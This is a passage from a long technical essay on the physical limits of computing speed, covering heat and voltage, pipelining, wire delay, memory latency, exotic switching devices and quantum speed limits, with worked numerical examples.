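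Better manufacturing can't remove this limit, because the spread of the electrons' energies depends on temperature, not transistor size. At room temperature, the spread corresponds to about 26 millivolts. People have tried cooling chips to narrow it, but the National Research Council found that the power and cost of refrigeration usually far outweigh the gains.

### What a faster clock costs in heat

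The heat that a chip gives off by switching, as opposed to leaking, follows from the energy per switch:

*dynamic power ∝ C × V² × f*

Here f is the clock rate and C is the total capacitance that the chip charges and drains in a typical cycle. If the voltage stays the same, doubling the clock rate doubles the heat. But a chip that already runs as fast as its gates allow needs a higher voltage to go faster, and heat rises with the square of the voltage.

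Suppose, with invented figures, that a processor runs at 2 gigahertz and gives off 20 watts. Its supply voltage is 0.45 volts and its threshold is 0.3 volts, so the excess that drives the current is 0.15 volts. To reach 4 gigahertz with the same gates, its designers have to halve CV/I. Raising the supply to 0.9 volts would halve it, because the charge that must be moved doubles while the excess voltage rises to 0.6 volts, which quadruples the current. The higher voltage multiplies the heat by four and the faster clock doubles it again, so the processor now gives off 160 watts.

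Two of the original processors side by side would finish just as many operations per second on 40 watts. This is the argument for multicore chips, and it applies only to throughput.

Raising the supply voltage also has a limited effect on speed. In this simple model, the delay is proportional to the supply voltage divided by its excess over the threshold voltage. Going from 0.45 to 0.9 volts cuts that ratio from 3 to 1.5, which doubles the clock rate. The ratio can never fall below 1, so no voltage would double the clock rate again, even if the chip survived.

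In 2011, the National Research Council put the physical limit of air cooling at about 130 watts per processor. Designers had approached that limit some years earlier. Markov recounts in *Limits on fundamental limits to computation* that Intel abruptly cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it packed so much power into a small area that it would have needed awkward cooling. The industry's roadmap had forecast 10-gigahertz processors for the generation of chips with 45-nanometre features, but the processors of that generation ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz.

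### Pipelining

Faster gates explain only part of the rise in clock rates before 2005. At the end of the 1980s, one clock period was long enough for a signal to pass through 60 to 90 inverters in a row, each driving four others. By 2003 and 2004, according to the National Research Council, a period was long enough for only 12 to 25, so clock rates had risen several times more than gate speeds.

Designers achieved this with pipelining, which cuts a long chain of gates into stages with storage circuits between them. At each clock tick, the storage circuits capture each stage's results and hold them steady for the next stage, so a new calculation can enter the first stage while earlier ones are still moving through the rest. It works like an assembly line, where a car may leave every minute although each car takes a day to build.

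The clock period must be at least as long as the slowest stage takes. In PC Gamer's *Intel explains why we don't have 10GHz processors by now*, Victoria Zhislina of Intel gives the example of a processor whose slowest stage takes 500 picoseconds, which limits the clock to 2 gigahertz. If the clock ticked every 250 picoseconds and nothing else changed, that stage would take two ticks. Doubling the clock rate would therefore make the processor hotter without making it faster.

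The clock period also has to include the time that storage circuits need to capture a value and pass it on. Cutting the logic into smaller pieces doesn't shorten this time. Suppose each of the 14 levels of gates in the 64-bit parallel-prefix adder takes 10 picoseconds, and each storage circuit adds 30.

| Stages | Levels of gates per stage | Clock period | Additions started per second | Time for one addition |
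|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 170 picoseconds | 5.9 billion | 170 picoseconds |
| 2 | 7 | 100 picoseconds | 10 billion | 200 picoseconds |
| 7 | 2 | 50 picoseconds | 20 billion | 350 picoseconds |
| 14 | 1 | 40 picoseconds | 25 billion | 560 picoseconds |

The 25-gigahertz adder in the last row takes more than three times as long to complete each addition as the 5.9-gigahertz adder in the first row. It would still get through a stream of independent additions about four times as fast, but it would be the slowest adder in the table for a running total, where each addition needs the previous result. Adding more stages could never bring the clock period below the 30 picoseconds that the storage circuits take.

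This makes clock rates an unreliable guide to latency. A higher clock rate shortens an addition only if the addition still fits in the same number of ticks, as it did on the Pentium 4 and does on current desktop chips.

Deep pipelines also use a lot of energy, because the storage circuits switch too. *The Future of Microprocessors* finds that, of several design techniques Intel used over the years, deep pipelining added the least performance for the energy it used. The approach peaked with the Pentium 4. The National Research Council estimates that if both chips were built in the same technology, the Pentium 4 would be about six times as fast as Intel's i486 of 1989 but would use 23 times the power. By 2011, designers had started to put more gates back into each stage.

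Clock rates stopped rising because two limits took effect at about the same time. Leakage kept engineers from lowering the voltage further, so every further increase in the clock rate added a lot of heat, and pipelining had already provided most of the speedup it could.

### Clock rates in 2026

Desktop processors' clock rates have risen slowly since then. According to SkatterBencher (2024), an overclocking site, Intel's Core i9-13900KS was the first processor sold with a clock rate of 6 gigahertz. That is slightly higher than AMD's 5.7. The Intel chip reaches 6 gigahertz only on one or two cores, and only for as long as temperature allows.

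Processors in data centres run slower because all their cores are usually busy at once. AI chips are slower still. Nvidia's recent ones peak at around 2 gigahertz, so a single addition takes longer on them than on a good gaming computer. But AI chips have thousands of independent multiplications to do, which can be spread across many slow units running at a low voltage. By the formula for dynamic power, this uses less power than doing the same work on fewer, faster units at a higher voltage.

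The roadmap doesn't foresee much change. The table sets the forecasts in IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2023 Update* (2023) beside the fastest chips on sale and the overclocking records. The forecasts are for base rates, which a chip can sustain with many cores working together. (IEEE's *IRDS Roadmap* page lists a 2024 edition and a 2025 update that have followed.)

| Chip | Clock rate | Clock period |
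|---|---|---|
| AI and graphics chips, base rate forecast for 2026 | 1.4 gigahertz | 0.71 nanoseconds |
| AI and graphics chips, base rate forecast for 2034 | 1.6 gigahertz | 0.63 nanoseconds |
| Server processors, base rate forecast for 2026 | 3.0 to 3.5 gigahertz | 0.29 to 0.33 nanoseconds |
| Server processors, base rate forecast for 2034 | 3.4 to 3.7 gigahertz | 0.27 to 0.29 nanoseconds |
| Graphics chip, overclocking record of November 2026 | 4.84 gigahertz | 0.21 nanoseconds |
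| AMD desktop processors, peak | 5.7 gigahertz | 0.175 nanoseconds |
| Intel Core i9-13900KS, peak | 6.0 gigahertz | 0.167 nanoseconds |
| Desktop processor, overclocking record of May 2026 | 9.21 gigahertz | 0.109 nanoseconds |

In the roadmap, the largest server processors grow from 128 cores to 640 over the same eight years, and their power rises from 450 watts to 700. Throughput would therefore rise several times over, while the clock period would shrink by only about 5 to 12 percent.

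An earlier edition, published by IEEE in 2020, was more pessimistic about heat. It forecast that processors would reach about 3.5 gigahertz in 2025, and that their top clock rate would fall after 2028 as wires and other sources of unwanted capacitance slowed the gates. It also forecast that, without better cooling, chips would have to slow down so often that their average clock rate would be only 0.8 gigahertz by 2034. These forecasts deserve some caution because the same community once expected 10 gigahertz, though that error was an overestimate.

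The shrinking that used to reduce CV/I is also coming to an end in some dimensions. Tom's Hardware reports that imec, a Belgian research centre that works with most of the large chipmakers, expects the spacing between neighbouring transistors to stop shrinking in 2030. Later gains in density would depend on new structures, such as transistors stacked on top of one another. Hiramoto and Wakabayashi (2024), in *Future Perspectives of CMOS Logic Innovation Beyond 2nm*, expect progress in speed and energy to slow but not to stop soon, and name the rapid rise in power density as one of the most serious problems. (CMOS is the standard way of building logic from silicon transistors.)

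Overclocking records show how much heat limits clock rates, because overclockers remove heat with little regard for expense. Hofer (2026), in *9206 MHz*, reports that an overclocker who goes by "wytiwx" ran one core of an Intel Core i9-14900KF at 9,206 megahertz in May 2026. The coolant was liquid helium, which boils about four degrees above absolute zero. The chip was hand-picked, according to heise online's *Record clock speed*, and the previous record was 9,118 megahertz. Khullar (2026), in *AMD's Radeon RX 9060 XT sets new GPU frequency world record*, reports 4,837 megahertz for a graphics chip cooled with liquid nitrogen.

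With nearly unlimited cooling, a current processor runs about one and a half times as fast as the fastest one on sale. An AMD chip held the clock-rate record, at 8.8 gigahertz, for about a decade until an Intel chip narrowly beat it in 2022, and the 2026 record is less than 5 percent higher. If heat removal were the only obstacle, overclockers would probably have raised the record much further in that time.

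Computers have still become faster at most tasks. Shape of Code's *cpu frequency not relevant to spec benchmark performance* (2025) looks at standard test results for 9,161 processors from 2017 to 2024 and suggests that the gains came from quicker access to memory, larger stores of data on the chip and better prediction of which instructions come next. These changes reduce the time the adder spends waiting for numbers, but they don't make the adder itself faster.

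### How much efficiency silicon has left

Because heat limits a chip, its future depends a good deal on how far the energy per operation can fall. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the most arithmetic operations a silicon chip could ever do per joule in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, a paper for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI.

Their model adds up two costs:

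*energy per operation = energy per transistor switch × number of switches + capacitance of the wires × V²*

Nobody knows the eventual value of any of these, so the three researchers gave each a range. A switch might use between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The lower end is about ten times the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit can release. One operation on 4-bit numbers might need between 30 and 3,000 switches and as many wires, averaging 12.5 to 190 nanometres in length. The supply voltage might be between 0.1 and 0.6 volts.

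Ho and colleagues then drew random values from these ranges many times and calculated the efficiency for each draw. The results centre on about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule for 4-bit numbers. If energy grows with the square of the number of bits, the figure for 16-bit numbers is 2.9 × 10¹⁴. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, performed about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule. The middle estimate is about 200 times the H100's efficiency, and Ho and colleagues give a plausible range of 50 to 1,000 times.

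The range is wide because several of the inputs span a factor of ten to a hundred. Voltage matters most to whether the upper part is reachable, because it is squared in the calculation. At 0.1 volts, an ordinary transistor would either leak heavily or deliver hardly any current. Ho and colleagues list the feasibility of lower voltages among questions for later work. The H100 dates from 2022, so newer chips have already used up some of the margin.

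Even the full 200-fold gain would mainly increase throughput. A chip could do 200 times as many operations for the same heat, but it would not finish any of them sooner, and if the saving came from a lower voltage, each gate would probably be slower. Ho and colleagues calculate that chips at the middle estimate, running for a year on as much energy as the whole world used in 2021, could do about 10³⁵ operations. That is about ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

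Chipmakers seem to have accepted the trade-off. The trade journalist Lammers reports that when TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, presented its 2-nanometre process in December 2024, the head of the development team stressed performance per watt.

### Devices that switch faster than silicon

Some switches are faster than silicon transistors, so a defender of premise 2 will want to know what happens when something else replaces those transistors.

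Many of the candidates to replace silicon transistors have the same leakage and voltage limits. Transistors made of carbon nanotubes, nanowires or graphene usually control current with an energy barrier, as silicon ones do, so they leak in the same way and need about the same voltage. The National Research Council cites a comparison in which the best transistor made from exotic high-speed materials was only about twice as fast as silicon at the same power.

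Some other devices don't need electrons to go over the barrier, but they are slower. In tunnelling transistors, electrons pass through it instead. These transistors could work at a lower voltage, but their currents tend to be small, which makes the delay CV/I large. Tiny mechanical relays hardly leak at all when open, but they have to move a solid part, which takes about a nanosecond, a hundred times the 10-picosecond gate delay in the examples above.

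The chip industry has chosen a slower switch before. In the 1970s, the fastest chips used bipolar transistors, which draw power even when they aren't switching. By the middle of the 1980s, most processor designers had moved to CMOS, whose gates were slower but used less than a tenth of the energy per operation. A chip could run far more of these gates without overheating, and the gates became fast as they shrank.

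**Terahertz transistors.** In 2014, engineers at Northrop Grumman, an American defence company, demonstrated a ten-stage amplifier chip that could amplify a signal at one terahertz, or a thousand gigahertz. Its transistors were made of indium phosphide, a material in which electrons move more easily than in silicon. The chip did no arithmetic.

Amplifying a steady wave at one frequency is easier than switching a logic gate, which has to swing all the way from one voltage to the other, settle there, and drive several more gates. The closest thing to a logic test for such materials is a frequency divider, a small circuit of storage elements that puts out one pulse for every few it receives. Indium phosphide dividers have worked at about 200 gigahertz, a fifth of the amplifier's frequency. A whole processor would be slower still, for the same reasons that silicon processors run well below the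 speed of a single silicon gate. It would also be hard to build, because these circuits draw current all the time and engineers can put only thousands of such transistors on a chip, compared with billions of silicon ones.

**Superconducting logic.** Some metals lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough. Two pieces of such a metal separated by a very thin barrier form a Josephson junction, which can pass on a voltage pulse lasting a picosecond or two. In the most developed kind of superconducting logic, a pulse between two clock ticks stands for 1, and the absence of a pulse stands for 0.

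The usually quoted record is 770 gigahertz, which a group at Stony Brook University reported in 1999. The device was a single flip-flop, a storage element that changed state with every incoming pulse and so halved the frequency. The researchers inferred its speed from the average voltages at its input and output, without following individual pulses.

Complete circuits are much slower. In 2019, researchers at Nagoya University and their colleagues presented a superconducting multiplier that ran at 48 gigahertz, and in 2020 a team from Kyushu and Nagoya universities presented a 4-bit processor that ran at 32 gigahertz. Both had clocks several times faster than any silicon processor's.

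But superconducting circuits reached these clock rates by pipelining at the level of single gates, so the clock rate alone is a poor guide to how soon an answer arrives. Each logic gate waits for its own clock pulse, as in the last row of the adder table. At 32 gigahertz a tick lasts 31 picoseconds, so an addition that passed through 14 such gates would take about 0.44 nanoseconds. A 5.7-gigahertz AMD chip, which adds in one tick, would finish in less than half that time. At 48 gigahertz the superconducting adder would still need about 0.29 nanoseconds, though a design made for low latency might do better.

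The junctions also need cooling to about four degrees above absolute zero. They are much larger than transistors, so a chip holds tens of thousands of them instead of billions, and nobody has a good superconducting memory of useful size. Markov describes some exotic superconducting circuits that can use less energy per step than the Landauer limit because they erase nothing, but he notes that they too apparently fail to scale. Superconducting logic is attractive at least as much for its low energy use as for its speed.

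**Switching with light.** The electric field of visible light reverses direction about every femtosecond, a thousandth of a picosecond. A strong enough laser pulse can push electrons back and forth in step with this field, and so can switch a current at near one petahertz, or a million gigahertz.

In 2022, physicists at the University of Rochester and the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg aimed two laser pulses at a strip of graphene between gold electrodes. The currents from the two pulses added up or cancelled out depending on the exact shape of the light waves, so the strip behaved like a logic gate with two inputs. In 2025, a group at the University of Arizona used light to switch the current through a graphene transistor in about 0.63 femtoseconds.

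Each of these experiments used a single device. The electronics that measured the current were far too slow to follow one switching event, so they recorded the charge that built up over a great many pulses. Nobody has made an adder this way. A basic obstacle is that the inputs are pulses of light and the output is a faint current, which can't produce the light that a second gate would need. The lasers that make such pulses also take up a laboratory bench.

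If someone solved all of these problems and cut the gate delay to one femtosecond, 14 levels of gates would take 14 femtoseconds, 10,000 times less than with the 10-picosecond gates in the examples. The gates would have to sit within 0.3 micrometres of each other, because light travels only that far in a femtosecond, and a signal going any further would spend more time between gates than inside them.

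## How distance and memory slow a calculation

Light travels one millimetre in 3.3 picoseconds. A signal on a chip usually takes far longer to cover the same distance, because the wire has to charge before the voltage at its far end changes.

### Why a thin wire is slower than light

Every wire has a resistance R, which slows the flow of charge, and a capacitance C, which determines how much charge the wire needs to change its voltage. The wire's own delay is roughly half of R × C. Both R and C are proportional to the wire's length, so the delay grows with the square of the length, and a wire twice as long takes four times as long to respond.

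According to MIT's lecture slides *Wires* (2005), a wire one millimetre long and a quarter of a micrometre wide has a resistance of 320 ohms and a capacitance of 160 femtofarads, so its own delay is about 26 picoseconds. A wire of the same kind ten millimetres long would have a delay of 2.6 nanoseconds, while light would cover the distance in 33 picoseconds.

The total delay in the one-millimetre example is 591 picoseconds because a weak gate, with a resistance of 3,000 ohms, supplies the charge. A gate ten times as strong would reduce the delay to about 90 picoseconds. Even with an infinitely strong gate, the wire itself would still cause a delay of 26 picoseconds.

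Engineers avoid the square law by cutting a long wire into segments and putting a repeater between them, usually an inverter that restores the signal to full voltage. Cutting a ten-millimetre wire into ten equal segments reduces its wire delay from 2.6 nanoseconds to 0.26, though the repeaters add their own delay. The total delay then grows in proportion to the wire's length. *The Future of Wires* (Ho, Mai and Horowitz, 2001) shows that this total is smallest when each segment's wire delay equals the delay of one repeater. With more segments than that, the extra repeaters add more delay than they remove.

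Repeaters also use energy, because each signal has to charge them as well as the wire. In the fastest arrangement, their inputs add 60 percent to the capacitance of the wire. Ho and colleagues preferred smaller repeaters, spaced further apart, which make the signal 13 percent slower but reduce the total capacitance by 30 percent. Markov wrote in 2014 that repeaters made up 50 to 80 percent of the gates in high-performance chips. *Beyond-CMOS Device Benchmarking for Boolean and Non-Boolean Logic Applications* (2017) cites earlier studies in which wires account for more than half of both the switching power and the delay of the critical path.

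*Emulating a large memory with a collection of small ones* (2012) estimates that a signal takes 155 picoseconds to travel one millimetre on a chip with 28-nanometre features, even with the best spacing of repeaters. That is about one forty-seventh of the speed of light. At that rate, a signal travels 1.1 millimetres in one clock period of a 5.7-gigahertz processor and needs about nine periods to cross a chip ten millimetres wide. Thicker wires are faster but fewer of them fit, so chips have a few layers of them for long distances.

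### What shrinking does to wires

When engineers shrink every dimension of a chip to 0.7 times its old value, a wire's cross-section halves while its length falls by 30 percent, so its resistance (R) rises by a factor of 1.4. Its capacitance (C) falls to 0.7 times its old value. The wire's delay, which is proportional to R × C, therefore stays the same, while under Dennard's scaling rules the gates switch in 0.7 times the time.

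*Lattice QCD and the Computational Frontier* (2022), a paper on computers for particle physics, concludes that wire delay depends almost entirely on a wire's proportions and sets a floor that faster transistors can't lower. This is a little too strong, because engineers can change the proportions. For years they made wires narrower but kept them nearly as tall, so the resistance of short wires stayed roughly constant as their capacitance fell. Ho and colleagues expected the wires between neighbouring gates to keep pace with the gates under optimistic assumptions, and to fall behind by a factor of four over six generations under pessimistic ones.

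Wires that cross the whole chip do worse because they don't get shorter. Chipmakers use the extra room for more circuits instead of making the chip smaller. Horowitz (2000), in *VLSI Scaling*, estimated that the delay of a fixed-length wire doubles relative to gate delay with each generation. Repeaters keep the wire's delay about constant, but the gates still get faster. Ho and colleagues objected that a well-known industry graph exaggerated the gap by comparing these long wires with transistors that had nothing to drive.

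Wires have since become so thin that copper conducts poorly in them. An electron in copper travels 39 nanometres on average before it collides with something, and in a wire narrower than that it often hits the sides. A copper wire 10 nanometres wide has about ten times the resistivity of a thick one, according to *Cobalt Binary Compounds for Advanced Interconnect Materials* (2026). Copper also needs a lining to keep its atoms from drifting into the insulation, which takes up part of the wire's width.

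*A Transport Framework for Evaluating Nanoscale Interconnect Materials* (2026) compares copper with ruthenium, cobalt, molybdenum and iridium. Electrons travel less far between collisions in these four metals, so their wires lose less conductivity when made narrower. *Role of surface states and band modulations in ultrathin ruthenium interconnects* (2026) reports that ruthenium already outperforms copper in very thin layers and can do without the thick lining. But all four metals conduct worse than copper in bulk. Using them can reduce the conductivity lost as wires shrink, but it won't make thin wires as good as the thicker copper wires of older chips.

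A 64-bit adder is small, and its wires shrink along with it. But the long wires between the adder and the memory that supplies it have become slower relative to the adder.

### How much fits within reach of light

A better conductor can only bring signals closer to the speed of light, c. Over longer distances, signals already travel close to that speed. Sandberg gives 50 to 99 percent of c for electric cables and about 70 percent for optical fibres. In a time t, a signal can travel at most ct, which is 30 centimetres in a nanosecond and 6 centimetres in one clock period at 5 gigahertz.

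This limits how much data can take part in a short calculation. Suppose the result appears at some point, a time t after the calculation starts. A bit can affect the result only if it starts out no more than ct from that point, so all the bits that matter lie in a sphere of radius ct. The volume of the sphere is (4π/3)(ct)³. If a material can store at most ρ bits per unit of volume, then:

*number of bits ≤ (4π/3) × ρ × (ct)³*

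According to Markov, the spacing of atoms limits even radical designs to about one device per nanometre. In three dimensions, that is about one bit per cubic nanometre if each device stores one bit. The bound for a sphere of radius ct is then about 4.2 × (ct)³ bits, with ct in nanometres.

| Time | Furthest a signal can travel | Most bits that can affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 30 centimetres | 10²⁶ |
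| 0.2 nanoseconds (5 gigahertz) | 6 centimetres | 9 × 10²³ |
| 1 picosecond | 0.3 millimetres | 10¹⁷ |
| 1 femtosecond | 300 nanometres | 110 million |
| 0.01 femtoseconds | 3 nanometres | 110 |

Each tenfold cut in time reduces the data within reach a thousandfold. A processor with a clock period of one femtosecond could draw on at most 14 megabytes in one tick, and only if memory filled all the space around it, leaving no room for logic, wires or cooling. If the processor had to request the data first, signals would have to travel both ways, which would halve the distance it could reach and leave less than 2 megabytes.

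The bound also sets a minimum time for a single addition. The top bit of a 64-bit sum depends on all 128 input bits, and the last row of the table allows only about 110 bits. So the addition takes at least 0.01 femtoseconds, however fast the gates are. Sandberg assumes denser storage, with one bit per atom. At silicon's density of about 50 atoms per cubic nanometre, the minimum falls to 0.003 femtoseconds.

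This lower limit applies to any computer made of ordinary atoms that has its inputs in place at the start. Addition times therefore cannot keep shrinking indefinitely, but a current processor still takes about 17 million times as long as the higher of the two figures.

### What distance does to large additions

The depth of the prefix adders described earlier grows with log n, but their delay grows that slowly only if a signal takes no longer to cross a long wire than a short one. Brent and Kung (1982) explicitly assumed this in *A Regular Layout for Parallel Adders* when they showed that a chip can add n-bit numbers in time proportional to log n.

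They considered this realistic because capacitance, not the speed of light, set the delay of wires, and a larger gate could charge a longer wire just as quickly. In an earlier paper, *The Chip Complexity of Binary Arithmetic* (1980), they restricted the claim to the small chips then in use or expected, for which it was a good approximation. In the MIT example, too, a stronger gate removes most of the delay of a one-millimetre wire, but it can't remove the part that grows with the square of the length.

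In 1985, Chazelle and Monier, in *A Model of Computation for VLSI with Related Complexity Results*, proposed a model in which the time to cross a wire grows at least in proportion to its length. (VLSI is the name for chips with very many transistors.) They accepted that larger gates could hide this effect on the chips of the day, whose wires were at most a few millimetres long, but they were interested in what happens as circuits grow. They proved that in this model, adding two n-bit numbers takes time that grows at least as fast as √n.

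The reason is mostly geometry. Each input bit takes up some area, so 2n bits on a flat chip cover a region whose width grows at least like √n. The top bit of the sum depends on every input bit, and some of them must be about that far from where it is computed. In a solid block the bits can pack more closely, and the distance grows only like the cube root of n. *Architecture of a Quantum Multicomputer Optimized for Shor's Factoring Algorithm* applies this limit to every algorithm in which a signal has to reach all parts of the computation, and accepts log n as the time for addition only until travel time matters. *Fast Arithmetic in Algorithmic Self-Assembly* (2013) proves the same two growth rates for a very different kind of adder, made of tiles that compute by attaching to one another.

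A designer might try to avoid the problem by feeding the numbers in gradually, so that the chip never holds all the bits at once. Jin, Williams and Young (2023) allow for this in *A VLSI Circuit Model Accounting For Wire Delay*, where chips can take in bits anywhere on the surface and at different times. This helps a lot for some tasks. For example, a chip n^(1/3) units wide can check whether n bits are all 1 by taking in n^(2/3) bits at a time, and it finishes after about n^(1/3) rounds.

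Jin and colleagues proved that the time to add two n-digit numbers grows at least like √n, and they found a design that comes close to this. The time grows this fast because a digit may have to wait for its carry, and the chip needs area to store the digit in the meantime. If the chip may read every input bit twice, the time falls to about n^(1/3). When wire delays are included, the time for multiplication also grows close to √n, nearly the same rate as for addition.

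None of this matters much for numbers of ordinary size. The next table uses invented but plausible figures: 10 picoseconds per gate, a prefix adder that occupies one square micrometre per column, and a signal that has to travel between opposite corners of the square along its sides.

| Length of the numbers | Time in gates | Travel time at 155 picoseconds per millimetre | Travel time at the speed of light |
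|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 140 picoseconds | 2.5 picoseconds | 0.05 picoseconds |
| 1,024 bits | 220 picoseconds | 10 picoseconds | 0.2 picoseconds |
| About a million bits | 420 picoseconds | 320 picoseconds | 7 picoseconds |
| About a billion bits | 620 picoseconds | 10,000 picoseconds | 220 picoseconds |

Real adders lose more time to wires than this, because their signals take less direct routes and each wire adds to the load on a gate. Still, the square-root term overtakes the logarithmic term only at a few million bits. Ignoring the square-root term causes a small error when designing a 64-bit adder, but a large one for a circuit the size of a whole chip.

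Geometry also limits how much parallel hardware can speed up a long computation. In t steps, a signal can reach only about t² parts of a flat machine. Each part can do at most t steps in that time, so together they can do at most about t³. A computation that takes T steps on one processor therefore needs at least about T^(1/3) steps on a flat machine of any size, and at least about T^(1/4) on a three-dimensional one. For a trillion-step computation, these minimums are about 10,000 steps on a flat machine and 1,000 on a three-dimensional one. Markov credits the result to a 1988 paper by Fisher and considers it one of the few fundamental limits that come reasonably close to what machines actually do.

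The solid machine would need more layers as it grew, and the heat from each layer would have to escape through the others. For this reason, Chazelle and Monier doubted that designers would give up flat circuits, which leave the third dimension free for cooling. Chipmakers do now stack memory, which gives off less heat than logic.

### Fetching the numbers

Distance is one reason a processor has several kinds of memory. The few numbers it is working on sit in registers, right next to the adders. Copies of recently used data sit in caches, which are larger and slower the further they are from the adders. Everything else is in main memory, on separate chips. The table gives typical round figures for recent desktop processors. The last column counts consecutive additions of 0.175 nanoseconds each.

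| Where the number is | Typical size | Wait | Additions in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Under a few kilobytes | None beyond the addition's own clock period | |
| First-level cache | 48 kilobytes | 0.7 nanoseconds | 4 |
| Second-level cache | 1 megabyte | 2.5 nanoseconds | 14 |
| Third-level cache | 32 megabytes | 9 nanoseconds | About 50 |
| Main memory | 32 gigabytes | 80 nanoseconds | About 460 |

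Each of these waits is the full delay to a program, from working out the address inside the processor to getting the data back, as Chips and Cheese's *Pushing AMD's Infinity Fabric to its Limits* explains. Waits for main memory vary most and are commonly 70 to 100 nanoseconds, enough time for 400 to 570 additions. A processor with sixteen cores and four adders in each could finish about 29,000 independent additions during one 80-nanosecond fetch.

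Very little of the 80 nanoseconds is due to the speed of light. Memory modules sit about 10 centimetres from the processor, and a signal at half the speed of light gets there and back in 1.3 nanoseconds. The rest is spent passing the request through several queues, finding the right cell among billions, and detecting the tiny charge stored in it. A much shorter wait is physically possible, but memory makers have put most of their effort into capacity and throughput.

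*Memory access is O(N^[1/3])* (2025) argues that the time to reach an item in a memory of size N grows like the cube root of N. In a solid block of memory, eight times as much data fits within twice the distance. The figures in the table are close to this rule. Main memory is about 700,000 times the size of the first-level cache, so the rule predicts a wait 89 times as long, and the actual wait is 114 times as long. The agreement must be partly a coincidence, because distance explains little of the wait for main memory, and the caches are flat circuits, for which a square root would be the natural guess.

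For a big enough memory, access time would have to grow at least as fast as the cube root of the memory's size. Overload's *Hard Upper Limit on Memory Latency* cites an earlier calculation that storing 2¹²⁸ bytes at one bit per atom would take 54 cubic kilometres of silicon. If that silicon formed a ball with a processor at the centre, light would need 16 microseconds to reach the surface and return, enough time for the processor to do about 90,000 additions.

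Chipmakers shorten the average wait for data by storing more of it near the processor cores. AMD's Venice-X, a server processor planned for the second half of 2027, will have 1,152 megabytes of third-level cache, some of it stacked vertically, according to *AMD's Venice-X CPU launches in 2027 with 1152 MB of 3D V-Cache* (Tom's Hardware). Its clock will reach 5.15 gigahertz, so light could travel 5.8 centimetres in one clock cycle.

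Processors also hide the wait by requesting data before they need it. This works well when a program reads a long list in order, as a program running a language model does when it reads the model's stored parameters. Throughput then matters more than latency. Requesting data early fails when each item contains the address of the next. A program that follows such a chain through main memory and does one addition per item processes about 12 million items a second. It would be about 0.2 percent faster if the additions took no time.

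## What quantum mechanics and thermodynamics allow

Even a gate right beside its inputs needs some time to change its output. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum for this time, and that minimum depends on energy. Thermodynamics sets a minimum for the heat that some operations give off. Only the quantum limit is directly about time, though people often quote both as limits on computing speed.

### Two speed limits

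A device can use two states as 0 and 1 only if it can tell them apart. If two quantum states overlap, no measurement can distinguish them with certainty. Physicists call two states orthogonal if they don't overlap. A quantum speed limit is the minimum time a system with a given energy needs to change into a state orthogonal to its initial one.

Energy matters because it determines how quantum states change. A system can be in a superposition of several energy levels, so that a measurement would find each level with some probability. Each level has a phase that turns like the hand of a clock, faster for higher energies. Nothing observable changes if the state has only one level, but if it has several, their phases drift out of step and the state gradually becomes a different one.

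Let E be the mean energy, counted from the system's lowest possible level, and ΔE the spread (the standard deviation) of the energies. With h for Planck's constant, the two limits are:

*Mandelstam–Tamm: t ≥ h/4ΔE*

*Margolus–Levitin: t ≥ h/4E*

Deffner and Campbell (2017), in *Quantum speed limits*, trace the first bound to Heisenberg's uncertainty relation for energy and time, whose meaning was unclear for almost twenty years. Mandelstam and Tamm then showed that the relation concerns how long a system takes to change, rather than how precisely anyone can measure it. Their bound depends on the spread of the system's energy, which a tiny probability of an enormous energy can make as large as one likes while the mean stays small. The bound alone would therefore let a system with little energy change arbitrarily fast. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, ruled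 this out with a bound that uses only the mean energy.

Their proof takes a few lines. Suppose a measurement would find the energy Eₙ with probability pₙ. After a time t, the hand of that level has turned through an angle xₙ = 2πEₙt/h. The new state is orthogonal to the old one only if the averages of cos xₙ and sin xₙ, weighted by the probabilities, are both zero. For every angle x from zero upwards:

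*cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)*

Now average both sides over the levels. The cosines and sines drop out, and the average angle is 2πEt/h, which leaves:

*0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t ≥ h/4E*

The two sides of the inequality are equal only at angles of 0 and π. A system therefore reaches the limit if and only if it has two levels, at energies 0 and 2E, with equal probability. After a time h/4E, the upper level's hand has made half a turn and the lower level's hand hasn't moved.

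Both bounds apply at once, so the longer of the two times is the minimum. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, proved that systems can get arbitrarily close to this combined limit for any mean and spread of energy. (Some papers print h/2E instead of h/4E. Margolus and Levitin derived the larger figure for each step of a long sequence of distinct states.) Heat and noise keep real systems a little slower. According to *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025), a system with a nonzero probability of being in each of its possible states can never reach the limit exactly.

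### One electronvolt, one femtosecond

An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it crosses a potential difference of one volt. Planck's constant, h, is 4.14 × 10⁻¹⁵ electronvolt-seconds, so a system with a mean energy of 1 electronvolt needs at least 1.03 femtoseconds to change into a distinguishable state. Doubling the energy halves this minimum time.

| Mean energy | Least time for one change | Where such energies occur |
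|---|---|---|
| 0.00000003 electronvolts | About 30 nanoseconds | Flipping a quantum bit on an IBM chip |
| 1 electronvolt | 1 femtosecond | Chemical bonds |
| 1 billion electronvolts | 10⁻²⁴ seconds | The mass of a proton, converted to energy |

The formula alone doesn't set a minimum calculation time, because a thousand times the energy always allows a thousandth of the time. A minimum requires a limit on the energy, and in ordinary matter chemical bonds provide one. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) puts the energy of a covalent bond in a biological molecule at about 1 electronvolt. A part that changed state much more often than 10¹⁵ times a second would need more energy than the bonds holding it together, and Sandberg concludes that the device would begin to break up. Some bonds are several times stronger than 1 electronvolt, so the figure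 is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

A rate of 10¹⁵ changes a second is about 175,000 times the clock rate of a 5.7-gigahertz processor, which matches Sandberg's estimate of five orders of magnitude.

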